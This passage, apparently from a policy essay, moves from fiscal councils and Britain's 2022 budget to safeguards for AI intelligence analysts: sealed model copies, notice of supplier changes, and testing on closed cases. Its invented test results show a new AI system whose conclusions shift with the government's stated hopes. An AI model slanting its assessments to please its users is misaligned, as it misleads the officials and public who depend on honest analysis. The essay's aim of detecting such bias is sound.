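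In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger then studied countries that use the euro, where EU rules limit government deficits to 3% of national income. Governments that had broken the limit tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't come. The bias was smaller where an independent institution provided the forecasts. In later work, Frankel and Schreger found that between 1999 and 2007 euro governments had avoided forecasting deficits above the limit, while private forecasters had not. The private forecasters faced the same economic uncertainty but had no rule to satisfy, so politics is a likelier explanation than uncertainty for the governments' forecasts.

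Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found a similar result for EU countries in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019). A fiscal council is a public body that checks or produces the government's forecasts. Countries with one made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and kept to their fiscal rules more closely.

These studies can't show that the councils caused the improvement. Suppose honest governments overstate their finances by 0.2% of national income and wishful ones by 1%, whether or not they have a council. If only the honest governments create councils, the councils will appear to reduce the bias by 0.8 percentage points even though they have no effect. Since 2013, EU law has required euro countries to use economic forecasts that an independent body produces or endorses. This reduces the problem because reluctant governments have had to take part, but they can still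 appoint councils that won't challenge them.

A government can also get rid of a watchdog it finds awkward. In 2010 Hungary's fiscal council criticized the new government's budget plans. Within months the government had cut off funding for the council's staff, and parliament had replaced the council with a much weaker body.

### The British budget of September 2022

Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the official forecasts. The government may disagree with them, but it has promised to explain why to Parliament, which amounts to a duty to respond.

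On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor of the exchequer, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in office and had offered to update it, but he didn't ask it to. At the time the OBR couldn't publish a forecast on its own initiative, so nobody outside the government could see the draft.

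Investors reacted badly, and the pound fell to a record low of about $1.03 the next Monday. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4% before the announcement to about 5% five days after it, when the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and Liz Truss, the prime minister, announced her resignation six days later.

The missing forecast was only part of the trouble. Investors also disliked the unfunded tax cuts, interest rates were rising around the world, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made bond prices fall much further. A published forecast might have alarmed investors sooner. But leaving it out made the government look as if it had something to hide, and ministers soon promised to publish one.

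In 2024 a new government passed the Budget Responsibility Act. The Treasury must now request an OBR report before it announces any lasting package of tax or spending measures worth at least 1% of national income in a year. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell a parliamentary committee and produce its own report as soon as it can. A chancellor can still ignore the forecast but can no longer prevent one by failing to request it. Temporary emergency measures are exempt.

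### What does not carry over to secret intelligence

Economists find out within a year or two whether a budget forecast was right, and they can compare hundreds of forecasts. Intelligence estimates about secret factories are rarer and harder to check. Outsiders can also build their own budget forecasts from public data, but an opposition party cannot intercept calls to make its own intelligence estimate.

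Publicity was a large part of what stopped the policy in Britain. Investors stood to lose money if the government's sums were wrong, so they reacted within hours and made the policy too expensive to continue. A prime minister who ignores a secret report on a pesticide plant faces no such pressure from investors. A committee with security clearance might question him, but it can't put financial pressure on him, and its members may belong to his party.

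The right to report without being asked should carry over better. An agency could have a duty to send its estimate to the prime minister and a cleared committee whenever the military begins detailed planning for a strike. The prime minister would then gain nothing by not asking for one. A fixed rule would also make a report look less like an attack on him, just as the OBR's forecast before a budget isn't seen as an attack because it is routine.

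### The safeguards for an AI analyst

Before an agency switches AI analysts, it can test the old and new systems on the same past questions whose answers are now known, giving each system only the documents that analysts had at the time. This may be the most useful safeguard for an AI analyst, and nobody could apply it to people.

Test cases that never became public are better, because a model's training data may include how a famous event ended. The supplier must not see the cases, or it could train its system to pass. The agency that wants to switch systems shouldn't choose them, because it could leave out the questions on which the old system was right and the minister was wrong. A public audit office with security clearance could hold the cases and replace them as they become known.

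To rerun old questions, an inquiry would need a stored copy of the old system, and the company may object to handing over a valuable model. The government could accept a sealed copy on a secure server that only the audit office and the company together can unlock, as long as the contract requires the company to cooperate.

An oversight body would receive notice of each significant change before it took effect. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress can still require notice and a waiting period, which gives legislators time to ask questions or cut funding. Because of the ruling, an American version would have to leave the choice of supplier to the executive.

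Finally, the CIA would keep every report, filed under the name and version of the system that produced it. It would mark any retracted report as retracted and leave the original where a cleared investigator could find it.

### One change of supplier

Suppose the prime minister's office wants to replace its AI analyst, which has reported that the factory probably makes pesticide. The office gives the committee 30 days' notice and says the new system is faster and more accurate. That may be true, and it may also be an excuse. The audit office seals a copy of the old system, along with its instructions and the factory file.

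The audit office then runs both systems on 100 closed cases. It writes three versions of each case: one that doesn't mention what the government hopes to hear, one that says the government hopes for a particular answer, and one that says it hopes for the opposite. It runs each version five times on each system, for a total of 3,000 reports. The systems can probably write these in a few days, though experts may need months to prepare the cases.

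The invented results are:

| | Old system | New system | New system with an added warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the file mentions no preference | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Cases in which the conclusion changes with the government's stated hope | 3 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

A test of accuracy alone would have favoured the new system. But the new system's conclusions depend much more on what the government wants. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 3 and 15 well under 1% of the time. With only ten cases, the audit office might have seen no difference, so small countries with few closed cases would have trouble running a convincing test.

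The audit office also runs both systems on the factory file. The old one reports "probably pesticide". The new one gives the same answer when the prime minister's speech promising the strike is left out of the file, but reports "probably nerve agent" when it is included. The speech contains no evidence about chemicals, so this change can't be an improvement.

The committee can still accept the supplier. So and Imas found that an explicit warning about a conflict of interest removed most of the bias in their experiment, so the audit office adds one to the system's instructions. The number of changed conclusions falls to 5, and the conclusion of the factory report returns to pesticide. The prime minister's office can now have the faster system, as long as the warning stays in the instructions and any attempt to delete it counts as another change.

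If the prime minister insists on the system without the warning, he can have it, but he must sign a statement of his reasons, and the committee keeps both factory reports. When he later tells parliament that his new AI analyst supports the strike, the committee's members will know what the analyst reported before anyone showed it his speech.

The test need not delay the switch much. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Anthropic's products, which would have left plenty of time for such a test. The test would cause more delay if a second approved system were already ready to use. If the old system has a serious security flaw, the office should be able to turn it off the same day and run the comparison afterwards.

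### Who could still defeat each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed delivery | A leader who doesn't read the report, or an aide who sums it up misleadingly |
| A second audience | A committee majority loyal to the leader, or officials who restrict its access to secret files |
| Duty to respond | Staff who give the same vague reasons every time |
| Protection from removal | Officials who control budgets and security approvals, or a majority that repeals the law |
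| Comparison on closed cases | Whoever chooses the cases, or a supplier that obtains them in advance |
| Preserved versions and retained reports | Whoever controls the only copy |
| Notice of changes | An official who describes a major change as routine maintenance |

The prime minister could also keep the honest system and add an agreeable one, and a rule that covered only replacements would not apply. The notice requirement would have to cover every AI system whose assessments reach him, including one that an aide uses on a private subscription, though nobody could reliably enforce it in that case.

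A prime minister with a firm majority and a loyal committee could overcome nearly all of these safeguards. They would be more useful against an aide who secretly edits the AI's instructions, or a minister who expects nobody to notice a change of supplier. To overcome the safeguards openly, the prime minister would need help from more people, any of whom might refuse or tell someone.

### The case against strong backing

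Voters choose leaders to make decisions, but they can't remove an AI analyst or the auditors who protect it. A leader who has to justify himself each time he departs from a machine's advice may start to follow it to avoid trouble, even on matters that are his to decide. Tompkins adds that there is no clear line between improper political influence and ordinary responsiveness to leaders' needs. A prime minister may properly tell his analyst to spend less time on wheat and more on missiles, for example.

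None of these safeguards takes the decision away from the leader. A duty to respond can make his authority clearer. He might write, "I accept that the factory probably makes pesticide, but a 27% chance of nerve agent is more risk than I will take." That is a legitimate reason, and parliament can judge it. The duty works against him only if he would be ashamed to write down his real reason. The duty should apply only to a few grave decisions, such as the use of force, because a leader who had to sign 50 statements a week would leave them to his staff.

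A protected system may also be wrong. The OBR is independent and respected, but throughout the 2010s it kept forecasting a recovery in British productivity that did not come. AI models also go out of date quickly, so a rule that made them hard to replace could leave a government with a poor analyst while its rivals used better ones. If officials relied on one protected system, they might stop looking for its mistakes.

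The rules should therefore protect the comparison between a system and its replacement, rather than the system itself. In the example, the government got its more accurate analyst without the slant. The rules would give no grounds for keeping a system that did worse than its replacement on closed cases and was no more honest. This answer is incomplete, because old cases may be a poor guide to a new kind of weapon, and two systems may share an error that the comparison can't reveal.

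The hardest objection is that recording dissent may drive decisions into informal channels. Leaders already use them. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a private messaging service, with some messages set to delete automatically. In 2004 an official British inquiry led by Lord Butler criticized the informal way Tony Blair's government had made decisions about Iraq, because ministers outside a small circle had little chance to challenge them. These cases show how easily leaders can do without formal meetings, though neither shows that strict record-keeping caused the informality. If new rules led to more informal decisions, an honest analyst might have less influence than it has now.

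Attaching the duty to the order rather than the discussion would help. A prime minister can decide on a strike over dinner, but pilots need written orders to carry it out, and lawyers usually review the targets. If the order form had to include the latest assessment, or a signed statement that nobody had sought one, he couldn't avoid the record by having the discussion elsewhere. But he may have made up his mind by then, and the analyst will have missed its best chance to change it.

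A second audience also brings back the danger that Rovner described, since a leader has more reason to distort an assessment that his opponents will see. Betts thinks that policymakers would tolerate disagreement more easily if it stayed secret, and that most leaks probably come from the departments that receive intelligence rather than the agencies that produce it. Each new reader therefore adds some risk of a leak. These dangers are a good reason to keep the committee to five people instead of 50, and to send it the assessment before the leader has committed himself in public. They are a weaker reason to send the assessment to the leader alone, because the prime minister could then suppress the factory report without consequence.
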